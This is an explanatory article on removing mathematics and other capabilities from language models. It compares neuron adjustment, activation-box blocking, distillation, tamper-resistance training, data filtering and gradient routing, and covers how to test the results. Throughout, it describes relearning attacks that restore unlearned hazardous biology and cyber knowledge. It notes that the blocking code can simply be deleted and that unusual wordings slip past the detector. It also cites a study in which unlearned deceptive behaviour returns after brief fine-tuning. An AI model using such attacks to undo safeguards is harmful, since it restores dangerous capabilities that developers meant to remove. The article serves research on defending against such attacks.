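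Suppose that a neuron has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on GSM8K, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on MBPP. Three different values would fare as follows:

| Value v | p_f (mathematics) | p_r (coding) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.352 | Stays at 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.484 | 0.130 | Becomes 1 with probability 0.79 |
| 2.5 | 0.484 | 0.018 | Becomes −1 with probability 0.97 |

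A value of 2.5 is typical of mathematics and rare in coding, so the method almost always changes it to −1, which nearly closes the gate. A value of 0.5 is typical of coding, so the method leaves it unchanged, and the neuron can still work normally while the model writes a program.

Adjusting more neurons made the four models forget more. MMLU scores hardly changed, although the models got slightly worse at MBPP when mathematics was the target. Unlike pruning, the method also worked when coding was the skill to forget.

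The method's weakness is that it treats each neuron separately. A question about history may happen to push a few neurons into their mathematical range, and the method will then change them. Li and colleagues saw this problem when they made Llama-3-8B forget one of seven languages at a time. Forgetting German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also significantly damaged at least one of the other languages.

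### Drawing a box around mathematics questions

Key Space Detection, their other method, looks at all the neurons of a layer together. The activations just before W_out form a vector, which Li and colleagues call the key vector. They ran the model on GSM8K's training questions, recorded the key vector at the last token of each, and computed the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ for every neuron i. These define a box:

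μᵢ − α·σᵢ < vᵢ < μᵢ + α·σᵢ for every neuron i

At each generation step, the method checks whether the key vector in the last feed-forward layer lies inside the box. If it does, the software stops the model and returns the message "Your query is not valid."

The number α sets the width of the box. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with means of 1.0 and 0.2 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.05. If α is 2, the box covers values from 0.8 to 1.2 for the first neuron and from 0.1 to 0.3 for the second. The software blocks a question that produces the values 1.1 and 0.25, but lets the model answer one that produces 1.1 and 0.35, because a single value outside its range is enough to avoid the block. If α is 4, the ranges grow to 0.6–1.4 and 0–0.4, and the software blocks both questions.

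Real layers have thousands of neurons, and a question has to be inside the range for every one of them, so the box needs to be much wider. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, the box contained nearly all the GSM8K questions at α = 15. Between 15 and 20, it contained all of them and none of the coding questions from MBPP. Above 20, a few coding questions fell inside. Li and colleagues have no automatic way to find the right width, so it has to be found by trial and error.

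For most of the skills they tested, the method cut the target score by more than 80 per cent and other scores by less than 10 per cent. The developer can also use several boxes at once. With one box for GSM8K and another for MBPP, Llama-3-70B scored, in per cent:

| | GSM8K | MBPP | MBPP+ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.5 | 61.1 | 51.1 | 64.9 |
| With both boxes | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 64.8 |

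That is a relative loss of 83 per cent on GSM8K and 99 per cent on MBPP, with almost no change in MMLU. The scores make the method look somewhat better than it is, because in the main comparison Li and colleagues chose α so that the method forgot at least as much as the best version of Neuron Adjust, and they reported the best of three runs. Still, neither pruning nor Neuron Adjust came close to this combination of forgetting and retention.

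The tiny change in MMLU may even be a bad sign. Several MMLU subjects are mathematics, from elementary problems to abstract algebra, and if the detector recognised mathematics in general, the model should have lost most of its points on them. The detector probably didn't block these multiple-choice questions. It had learned the form of GSM8K questions, and the GSM8K test questions have the same form as the questions used to define the box.

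### Blocking compared with altering the model

Key Space Detection achieves these scores without changing any weights. The model processes the bakery problem as it always did, and nearly all the computation for the next token is finished by the time the software checks the last feed-forward layer. A low GSM8K score therefore shows only how many questions the detector caught. Neuron Adjust doesn't change the weights either. Both methods suppress the model's ability with extra code that runs alongside it, and anyone who can delete that code gets the original model back without any training.

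That may be all the developer needs for a model that people can reach only through an interface, such as the bank's assistant. A question outside the box gets exactly the answer the original model would have given, which no method that alters the weights can guarantee. Setting up the detector also takes little compute. Li and colleagues needed less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for Llama-3-8B. If the bank later wants calculations back, it can remove the box, and if it retrains the assistant, it can compute a new one.

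The bank would still have to test the detector on close pairs, such as questions that compare two fees and questions that multiply them. These two kinds of fee question are much harder to tell apart than word problems and programming tasks, and both may fall inside the box. An unusually worded mathematics question may also get past the detector. This is a nuisance for a bank, but where the blocked skill is dangerous, someone will look for such wordings.

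Blocking fails once the weights are public or stolen, because anyone who has them can run the model without the detector. It also doesn't work for Yang's ablation test, which requires a model that can no longer recall the theorem.

Altering the weights is necessary for these purposes, but it doesn't guarantee removal. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that widely used unlearning methods often create neurons that hide the target knowledge without erasing it. Further training, even on harmless instructions, can then bring it back.

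Deleting neurons comes closer to removal, because the deleted weights no longer exist in the released model. Fine-tuning also can't easily restore them, because training doesn't update the weights into or out of an inactive neuron, as *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) explains. The update to an outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's activation, which is zero. The update to an incoming weight depends on the outgoing weights, which selective pruning has also set to zero. Math Neurosurgery, however, zeroes single weights in neurons that are otherwise still active, so fine-tuning can restore them.

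A model can relearn a skill with its remaining neurons even if the deleted ones stay disabled. Pochinkov and Schoots expected pruning to be more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour rather than hide it, but they did not measure how quickly coding ability returned because retraining was too expensive. Siam and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models and recovered much of the lost accuracy. However, they had pruned the neurons least relevant to each model's speciality, so the recovery doesn't show how hard it would be to relearn mathematics after losing the most relevant ones.

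## Methods meant to make the removal last

Because fine-tuning easily undoes unlearning, some methods rebuild the model's weights or prepare the model to resist relearning. Others keep the domain out of the general weights during pretraining.

### Copying a model that never learned to multiply

Lee and colleagues used an experiment on arithmetic to show why the problem is so hard to solve. They generated a million arithmetic problems. The retain set was addition and subtraction with numbers from 1 to 50, and the forget set was multiplication and division with numbers from 1 to 20. No division left a remainder. Some problems were equations, such as 36 / 9 = 4, and others were short stories built from templates, such as one about two children combining their marbles.

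They then trained two models from scratch, each with about 300 million weights, for 1,000 steps, or about 100 million tokens. The reference model learned from all four arithmetic operations mixed with English web text. The never-trained model, which they call the oracle, learned from addition, subtraction and extra English text in place of multiplication and division problems. The reference model solved 87.5 per cent of addition and subtraction problems and 86.8 per cent of multiplication and division problems.

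Next, they trained the reference model to copy the never-trained model's predictions on text that covered all four operations. The loss was the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, and it fell almost to zero. No ordinary unlearning method gets this close, because it has no never-trained model to copy. They also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the never-trained model in the same way.

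All three models now behaved almost identically. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each of them on multiplication and division for up to 500 steps, at ten different learning rates. The copy that had started as the reference model relearned much faster than the never-trained model at every learning rate. The copy that had started from random weights relearned about as fast as the never-trained model. Since the two copies differed only in their starting weights, the reference model's weights must have preserved something useful for multiplication.

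A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose one part of the network computes a signal m that is strong when "84" is the right answer, and a later weight g passes the signal on by adding g · m to the score of "84". To copy a model that can't multiply, training only has to push g to zero. The gradient for the weights that compute m contains g as a factor, so those weights barely change once g is small. During relearning, the gradient for g is proportional to m, which is intact, so a few steps restore g. The never-trained model has to learn to compute such a signal first.

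Lee and colleagues didn't look inside their models to check whether this happened. But it fits an account by Jain and colleagues, in which fine-tuning typically learns a minimal "wrapper" on top of capabilities that remain in the model (quoted in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

The arithmetic task was very narrow. There are only 400 ways to pair two numbers from 1 to 20, so nearly all the test problems must have used pairs from the reference model's training data. The model may have memorized the products instead of learning a procedure for multiplying. But the same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which a smaller model that could use English and Korean copied one that could use only English. Korean is too complex to memorize as a small table, so the result probably holds for broader abilities too.

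### Distilling into new or damaged weights

The copy with random starting weights points to a remedy. The developer first hides the skill with an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a new network to copy the result. Training one model on another's predictions is known as distillation, with the unlearned model as the teacher and the new network as the student. The procedure has three steps:

1. Unlearn the domain. In the arithmetic experiment, maximum-entropy training needed only ten steps for this.
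2. Create a network with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Run both networks on the original training text and adjust the student until its predictions match the teacher's.

The text in the last step still contains multiplication problems with their correct answers. This does no harm, because the student learns from the teacher's predictions rather than from the next word in the text. After "7 × 12 =", the teacher spreads its probability over many tokens, so the student learns to do the same. The developer also doesn't have to find every multiplication problem in the training data. Lee and colleagues needed labels for less than 0.01 per cent of it.

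The result depends on the teacher. Before distillation, two of their arithmetic teachers had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| After maximum entropy | 79.5 | 1.3 |
| After RMU | 61.5 | 6.8 |

The students relearned multiplication and division more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a never-trained model. Distillation helped least with RMU. Lee and colleagues suggest this was because RMU produced a worse teacher, which had lost more of the arithmetic it was meant to keep and still solved some problems it was meant to forget.

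Distilling into a random network takes as many training steps as training the original model did. To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues propose UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. Instead of starting the student from random weights, UNDO damages a copy of the teacher and then repairs it by distillation. The starting weights are

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · β · N

where N is a set of random weights like those of a new network. The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to discard. The noise scale β sets the size of the random part. If α is 0, the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, and if both are 1, it starts as a random network.

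Suppose a weight is 0.50 and the random number drawn for it is 0.04. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.04, or about 0.202. At these settings UNDO mostly shrinks the weights, and the noise adds little. Shrinking them without noise can also work, and α affected relearning much more than β did.

After the damage, distillation continues until the student reaches 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the training data once. Lee and colleagues then measure how much of the protection of a never-trained model the student has gained:

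robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_never-trained − P_unlearned)

Here P is each model's performance on the forgotten tasks after relearning. If the unlearned model returns to 90 per cent accuracy, the never-trained model reaches 30 and the UNDO model reaches 45, the robustness is (90 − 45)/(90 − 30), or 0.75.

More damage gave more robustness but took longer to repair. In the language experiment, even α = 0.2 slowed relearning noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using what Lee and colleagues estimate is 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. They based this estimate on the number of training steps, but each distillation step also has to run the teacher, so it takes roughly a third more compute than an ordinary step. The real saving in compute may therefore be small, though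 the saving in labels is much larger.

UNDO did less well on Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion weights that Lee and colleagues had not trained themselves. They used UNDO to make the unlearning of hazardous biology and cyber security last. With α = 0.25, the model relearned this material more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score fell from 55 to 49 per cent. More damage lowered the score further, to 37 per cent at α = 0.35 and to 25 per cent, the level of guessing, at α = 0.6. Other methods had a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability.

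The likely reason is that Lee and colleagues did too little repair training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015 per cent of the amount in Gemma's original training. At α = 0.6, their small models needed about 20 per cent of their training data to recover in the arithmetic experiment and 35 per cent in the language experiment. Lee and colleagues expect a developer with the original data and more compute to do better, but nobody has yet shown this for a large model. The method is most attractive to developers who already plan to distil a large model into one that is cheaper to run, since unlearning the large model first takes little extra compute.

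### Training a model to withstand relearning

Other methods keep the existing weights but train them in anticipation of an attack. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, rests on the idea that unlearning leaves the model in a precarious spot. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, explains that NPO tends to end at a sharp minimum of the loss, where even a small change to the weights can reverse the forgetting. SAM therefore minimises the worst loss in the neighbourhood:

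L = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

Here δ is a small change to all the weights θ, and ρ is the largest size of δ that training considers. In each step, the optimiser moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that most increases the forget loss. It computes the gradient there, returns to the starting point and applies that gradient. The skill should then stay hidden even after small changes to the weights.

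According to the survey, NPO with SAM resists relearning about as well as a meta-learning method that needs much more compute. In the arithmetic and language experiments of Lee and colleagues, however, models with SAM deteriorated significantly as relearning went on. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also found that the gains from SAM were inconsistent and that SAM often reduced other abilities. These results are perhaps unsurprising, because fine-tuning for hundreds of steps can move the weights much further than ρ.

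Representation noising, or RepNoise, adds a loss that pushes the model's representations of forget examples towards random noise, to leave less information that fine-tuning could use. If the representation of "7 times 12" no longer contains anything useful about the numbers, later layers can't simply resume the calculation. Lee and colleagues found that this protection, too, weakened significantly under longer relearning in their arithmetic and language experiments. On Gemma, RepNoise held up better against some attacks, but it was much more vulnerable when the attacker first slightly shrank and perturbed the weights using the same formula as UNDO.

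Layered unlearning divides the forget set into parts and unlearns them in stages. For mathematics, the developer might first unlearn geometry while training the model to keep algebra and probability, then unlearn geometry and algebra while keeping probability, and finally unlearn all three. Changing what the model keeps at each stage is meant to make it suppress each part by a different mechanism. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on probability problems should then recover probability but not geometry. The method protects less against an attacker who has examples of every part, and mathematics problems are easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues cite layered unlearning among work showing that a few hundred fine-tuning steps, or fewer, can undo existing safeguards.

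Meta-learning goes further and rehearses the attack during training. The best-known version is TAR, short for tamper-resistant safeguards. TAR makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on the forget set and measures how much of the skill has returned. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack will recover less, while another term preserves general performance. In simplified form, the loss is

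L = L_forget(attack(θ)) + λ · L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated fine-tuning. Because every update requires many extra steps of training, the method is expensive. It also prepares the model only for attacks that resemble the simulated ones. Lee and colleagues note that TAR's own developers found some attacks that restored performance completely. In the time they spent on it, they could not find settings for TAR that kept the model's other abilities at a reasonable level. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments because of its cost and because earlier tests had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and made the model's text less fluent.

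They instead used a related method that needs less compute and combines circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. Circuit breaking trains the model so that its representations of forget examples are perpendicular to the original ones. Latent adversarial training then searches for changes to the representations that would bring the unwanted output back, and trains the model to resist them. The simulated attacker alters the representations rather than the weights. These models resisted prompt-based attacks well, but fine-tuning them on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly broke the protection.

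Newer methods have improved on these results without solving the problem. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests "immunization", which aims to make later fine-tuning on the unwanted task less effective. NPO alone lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 26 per cent, close to guessing, but relearning on 60 examples raised it to 63 per cent. With immunization, accuracy after the same attack was 36 per cent. That is a substantial difference, but an attacker may well be able to find ten times as many examples.

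Such protection can fail abruptly. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), which removes a behaviour instead of a task domain, uses a training term that takes relearning attacks into account. One model trained this way gave deceptive answers in about 4 per cent of cases after relearning on ten examples, and in about 84 per cent after relearning on 25.

The type of data an attacker fine-tunes on matters as well as the amount. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model can look robust when the attacker uses only retain data, yet recover most of the forgotten content when the attacker also uses forget data. Many evaluations also test too few learning rates. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested well-known unlearning methods against full fine-tuning on biology, and none prevented relearning once the experimenters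 had tried enough learning rates.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that neither its own method, K-FADE, nor any other method it tested withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning on related documents. But K-FADE's update can be stored and added to the weights again, and this lowered biology scores even in models that had since been trained directly on the forget set. A bank that fine-tunes its assistant on new product information could likewise reapply an update that removes mathematics after each round of training. This works only while the bank controls the weights, and the bank would still have to check how much the repeated update harms the assistant's other abilities.

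### Filtering the training data

All these methods start from a model that has already learned the domain. A developer who trains a model from scratch can instead filter the domain out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for knowledge related to biological weapons, using models with 6.9 billion weights trained on 550 billion tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pretraining data in two stages. First, a simple program searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers. This search caught about 8 per cent of the documents. A small classifier then selected which of those to remove. The whole filter took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had caught.

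The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. To see whether the knowledge would come back, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the biology papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted relearning far better than those with circuit breaking, and the researchers report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

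They caution that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run it could run it for longer. They think good training data would be harder to obtain, because experts have to collect it. That obstacle would hardly exist for mathematics, since anybody can download thousands of worked problems.

Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the biology questions. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection. However, no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such a passage. A model without mathematics might similarly solve some problems by imitating worked examples in its prompt, though a passage that states a fact is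 easier to use than one that teaches a method.

The biology result may not carry over well to mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. Filtering has been much less successful against toxic language. Mathematical skill comes partly from ordinary texts, which a filter based on a list of suspicious terms would miss.

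In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) studied skills directly, with chess as their main example. They trained small models to predict every move in recorded games except the replies to check. Those replies stayed in the models' input but provided no training signal as moves to predict.

A model trained in this way was missing only the rule that a player has to answer a check. It had learned which moves are good from the rest of the game. In positions with a check, it gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the threat to the king, compared with 2 per cent for a fully trained model. But when only legal replies were counted, its most probable move was the one the player had made in 64 per cent of positions, compared with 68 per cent for the fully trained model and 30 per cent by chance.

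Once Marosi and Antal restored the missing signal, the models learned to respond to checks in chess with less than 1 per cent of the tokens that a new network needed, or 3 to 7.5 per cent including some preparatory steps. To test whether any new rule would have been as easy to learn, they taught the models an artificial rule with scrambled moves. Both rules were equally hard for a new network to learn, but the partly trained models needed between 2.4 and 16 times as many tokens for the artificial rule as for the real one. Their advantage therefore came largely from what they had already learned about chess.

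The experiment also gives a formula for an imperfect filter. If the filter lets through a fraction f of the examples, the odds that the model gets a position right are

odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0)

where odds(1) belongs to a fully trained model and odds(0) to one that never received the signal, at the same level of general progress. Suppose a fully trained model is right 90 per cent of the time, so its odds are 9, and a model without the signal is right a third of the time, with odds of 0.5. If the filter misses 10 per cent of the examples, the odds are 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.35, which means that the model is right 57 per cent of the time. Missing a tenth of the examples leaves much more than a tenth of the lost ability in place. The formula predicted the results well for chess and for the capitals of countries, but other skills needed an adjustment fitted to the data.

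Skills returned with less retraining as the models improved. Marosi and Antal found the same on a larger scale when they withheld nearly all documents about Rust, a programming language, from a model with 7 billion weights. They also cite a study by Rathi and Radford, who filtered medicine out of the training data and then restored the model's medical ability with less than 0.2 per cent of the original number of tokens. This is consistent with the biology result, because the attack by O'Brien and colleagues used only about 0.06 per cent.

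Even complete removal of mathematics may not last long. A model trained on text about prices, dates and programs, but on no mathematics problems, will probably learn arithmetic much faster than an untrained network. Anyone with the weights and a few textbooks may therefore be able to restore the skill quickly.

### Confining the domain to weights that can be deleted

Filtering requires the developer to find nearly all of the domain's data. It also produces a model that can't do mathematics, so a developer who also wants a version that can has to train it separately. *Gradient Routing* (2024) addresses both problems by training the model on all the data but controlling which weights each example can change.

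Normally, every example produces a gradient for all the weights. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask, usually of ones and zeros, that depends on the example. When the model trains on the bakery problem, the mask could allow changes only in a small region of the network set aside for mathematics. After training, the developer deletes that region.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed this into selective gradient masking. They set aside one attention head (a small unit of the attention part) and 64 neurons in each layer for the domain, and treated the training data in three ways:

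| Data | What the model uses | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the domain | All weights | Only the domain's weights |
| Labelled as other material | All weights except the domain's | Only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | All weights | All weights |

Leaving out the domain's weights while training on other material prepares the model for their deletion. The main advantage over filtering is that this method can still work when the unlabelled data contains domain examples that the developer failed to recognise. Once the domain's weights have started to specialise, training on those examples mostly changes the same weights, even without a mask to restrict the updates.

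Shilov and colleagues measured this with a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1 per cent of the information had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

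They then trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia, routed the articles on biology and deleted the biology weights. For comparison, one filter removed only the biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. Relearning continued until each model predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens (millions) |
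|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Filter, biology only | 325 | 85 |
| Filter, with related subjects | 350 | 92 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 |

By this test, gradient masking removed biology as thoroughly as never training on it, while RMU only suppressed it. Shilov and colleagues found that the masked model's somewhat worse general performance may account for part of the difference in relearning speed between masking and the weaker filter. Masking made training about 5 or 6 per cent less efficient. The researchers measured only how well the models predict text, because models this small can't answer difficult questions about biology.

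Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a successor called GRAM on models with up to 5 billion weights. GRAM adds a small module for each domain to the feed-forward part of every layer. The output of the layer is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂ · E₂(h_in) + m₃ · E₃(h_in) + …

where h_in is the representation that enters the layer, E₁ is the main feed-forward part and each other E is a domain's module. Every m is a switch, set to 1 to include the module or 0 to leave it out. A company could train one model, give its accountants the version with the mathematics module and release the version without it. It would have to delete the module from the released weights, because a switch alone would protect the domain no better than the detector of Li and colleagues.

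How strictly GRAM separates the domains depends on a setting called auxiliary spread, the probability that an example from a domain also changes the main part of the network. A high value makes the model better at the domain but leaves more of the skill behind when the module is deleted. In their experiments on real data, Roland and colleagues set it to 0.5 and tested virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in models with 800 million weights. Deleting a module removed its domain about as well as filtering did. The models also resisted fine-tuning on about half a million tokens much better than models that had undergone ordinary unlearning, although Roland and colleagues describe that amount as what a limited attacker would use.

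A compute ratio expresses a model's loss on a domain as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In an experiment on children's stories, the ratio for a topic was 0.61 when its module was missing and 0.65 when stories on it were filtered out of the training data. The filtered model was trained without any stories on the topic, but it predicted them as well as an ordinary model almost two-thirds of the way through training, because it had learned most of what it needed from the other stories. As models grew larger, the gap between filtered and ordinary models on removed domains widened, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of the filtered models.

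None of these large experiments removed mathematics. Removing Lisp comes closest, since programming is also a skill, but the main part of the network still learned from other programming languages. The arithmetic experiments by Lee and colleagues are still the most direct evidence, but they used models far smaller than commercial ones.

Gradient routing would at least define clearly where mathematics ends. The general weights would learn whatever ordinary text requires, such as comparing two fees, and the mathematics weights would hold only what the labelled problems add. The developer would have less control over what is removed than with a list of tasks. If ordinary text teaches the model to multiply small numbers, that ability will survive the deletion. A bank that builds its assistant on somebody else's open model can use the method only if that model's developer has already set aside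 the weights for mathematics.

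## Testing with benchmarks and what a low score proves

Whichever removal method a developer uses, the quickest check is to give the model mathematics problems and count the correct answers. A low count doesn't show why the model failed, so the developer has to use several kinds of problem and run the same tests on the original model.

### Why GSM8K is too narrow

GSM8K is the usual choice for such a test. It has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, which require only the four basic operations of arithmetic, according to *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, OpenAI's model scored 55 per cent on problems of this kind in 2021, while a group of children aged nine to 12 scored 60 per cent. Two years later, the company's best model did very well on them.

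Models can now do mathematics far beyond school arithmetic. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a non-profit project, gave five AI systems ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and a system that builds on Astra solved nine. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with help from the company's model Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, and the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that it is correct.

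Other claims are harder to check. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a broad range of results on open problems, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians complain the laboratories' papers are almost impenetrable. One team found that the Lean code for OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes proof did not match the accompanying paper.

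Developers outside the large laboratories who want to remove mathematics have to start from an open model, and open models are weaker than the laboratories' own. The First Proof entrant built on Kimi K3, an open model, solved none of the ten problems. But GSM8K tests only grade-school word problems, so it covers none of the large body of algebra, geometry and calculus between that level and research.

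GSM8K also contains faulty problems. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) puts the share at 5 per cent. *KisMATH* (2025) found nine ambiguous questions and 11 wrong answers in a random sample of 1,000 test problems, or 2 per cent, but it checked only the problems where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the official answer. These faults hardly matter when a model scores zero, but they matter more when GSM8K is used as a retain test, because a few bad problems can hide or mimic a small loss.

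### A set of tests for mathematics

A better set of tests varies the problems in every way that might bring the skill back:

| Test | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New problems in the format used for forgetting | A florist ties 6 bunches of 9 roses and sells 2 bunches. How many roses are left? | Forgetting that reached only the training examples |
| Reworded or renumbered problems | The bakery packs 15 rolls in a box, fills 9 boxes and sells 4 | Memorised answers, or forgetting tied to one wording |
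| Easier problems | 4 × 12 | Single steps the model can still do |
| Harder problems | For which whole numbers n is n² + n divisible by 6? | Mathematics that the forget set didn't cover |
| Multiple choice | Are 36, 48, 60 or 84 rolls left? | Skill hidden by garbled writing |
| Free answers | The same question without options | A model that has only lost the ability to pick an option |
| Other languages | The bakery problem in Hindi | Forgetting limited to English |
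| Code | Write a program that prints the number of rolls left | The ability to set up a calculation |
| Other subjects | How much interest does a £200 loan at 3 per cent simple interest cost over two years? | Skill that survives when a question doesn't look like mathematics |

Templates make it easy to change the numbers in problems. In the bakery problem, let a be the number of rolls in a box, b the number of boxes filled and c the number of boxes sold, with c smaller than b. The answer is always (b − c) × a, so a program can generate as many versions as the developer wants. *GSM-Symbolic* does this for 100 GSM8K problems. *LPDS* (2026) describes variants of the set that leave out a sentence or add one or two.

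Ordinary models score lower when only the names and numbers in a problem are changed, so the developer has to compare the unlearned model with the original on the same versions of the problems. An unlearned model that solves the published problems but fails the changed ones has probably kept some memorised answers. If it fails the published problems but solves the changed ones, unlearning has affected little more than the published text.

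Easier problems are necessary because errors compound over several steps. If unlearning leaves a model with a 50 per cent chance of getting each step right, and the errors are independent, it will solve only 1.6 per cent (0.5⁶) of six-step problems. On a test made up of such problems, the model would appear to have lost nearly everything, even though it still gets half of all single steps right.

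Harder problems take more work to mark. A program can compare the final answers to competition problems, but proofs usually need a human reader, and First Proof brought together thirty experts for two days to grade proofs for its ten problems. Lean can automatically check proofs written in it, but a failure may only show that the model can't use Lean. For a small open model, MATH and a few simple proofs that the developer reads are probably enough.

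Tests in other languages need their own baseline. For *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) had native speakers translate the 100 templates to cover 15 languages, with local currencies and units. By their estimate, a model with 32 billion weights does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English. A low score in Marathi may therefore have nothing to do with unlearning. But if the score stays close to the original model's Marathi score, that would show that the forgetting was confined to other languages.

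When a model answers with a program, the computer that runs the program does the arithmetic. A model that writes `print((7 - 3) * 12)` has turned the word problem into a calculation, but it may no longer be able to multiply. The developer should therefore record these results separately. The bank can also use them to see what a customer could get from the assistant with its calculator.

Questions from other subjects can also use templates. *LPDS* uses two such sets, FinChain for finance and EngTrace for engineering. The bank should include questions about loans and interest, since its retain set may protect the mathematics in them.

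### Checking the original model first

A drop in the score means little if the original model didn't show its full ability. The base model in the MAST experiment solved 48 per cent of GSM8K problems with the experimenters' prompt, but its makers got 77 per cent with eight worked examples in the prompt. Suppose an unlearned version scored 45 per cent with either prompt. It would seem to have lost three points with the experimenters' prompt and 32 points with the worked examples.

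A low score can also make it look as though mathematics has been removed when it has not. Unlearning can change the style of a model's answers, so a prompt that suited the original may no longer suit the new version. The developer should look for the best prompt for each model separately and give both the same output limit. Enevoldsen and colleagues had to exclude two models that had not undergone unlearning. Either might have seemed to lack mathematics by score alone, but EuroLLM-1.7B ran past its limit of 4,096 tokens in 54 per cent of cases, and a small Qwen model returned almost nothing in 95 per cent.

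### Refusals, garbled text and wrong answers

A low score can have causes other than a lost skill. Suppose three unlearned models each solve 2 of 100 problems. One replies "I can't help with that" to nearly all the other problems, so it may still be able to solve them all. Another produces strings of meaningless characters, which points to damage well beyond mathematics. Only the third writes readable solutions with wrong steps or numbers, as expected of a model that lacks the skill. Even this is weak evidence, because one wrong step can spoil an otherwise sound solution, and the likelihoods the model assigns to the solution and to the final answer can change in opposite directions.

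Benchmarks usually don't separate these cases. Enevoldsen and colleagues mark any response without a readable final answer as wrong, because they consider giving the answer in the requested form part of the task. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) excludes truncated responses, responses that ended in an error, and problems that had no usable reference answer. The exclusions made up 1,682 of 63,876 records, or 2.6 per cent. Both rules are reasonable for ordinary models, but with an unlearned model, counting unreadable responses as wrong exaggerates the loss of mathematics, and leaving them out conceals the damage to everything else. It is better to report separate counts of correct answers, wrong answers, refusals, garbled responses and truncated responses.

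The marking program can make mistakes too. *Auditing the Judge* marks GSM8K answers by comparing the numbers. For MATH, it first standardises the notation, but still misses some equivalent answers. Such a program might not recognise x(x + 2) as equal to x² + 2x. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists such failures, ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys as reasons a test item can be invalid. If unlearning makes a model write its answers differently, some of the measured forgetting will be marking error. Reading a hundred or so of the answers marked wrong should reveal this.

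Adding an option to decline can also help. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a model that had unlearned hazardous biology with NPO and scored 26 per cent on four-option questions. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90 per cent of the time. It probably wasn't refusing, since it wrote gibberish when it had to answer in its own words. NPO had probably made the letters A to D so unlikely that the model would choose any other letter.

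### What chance and a score of zero imply

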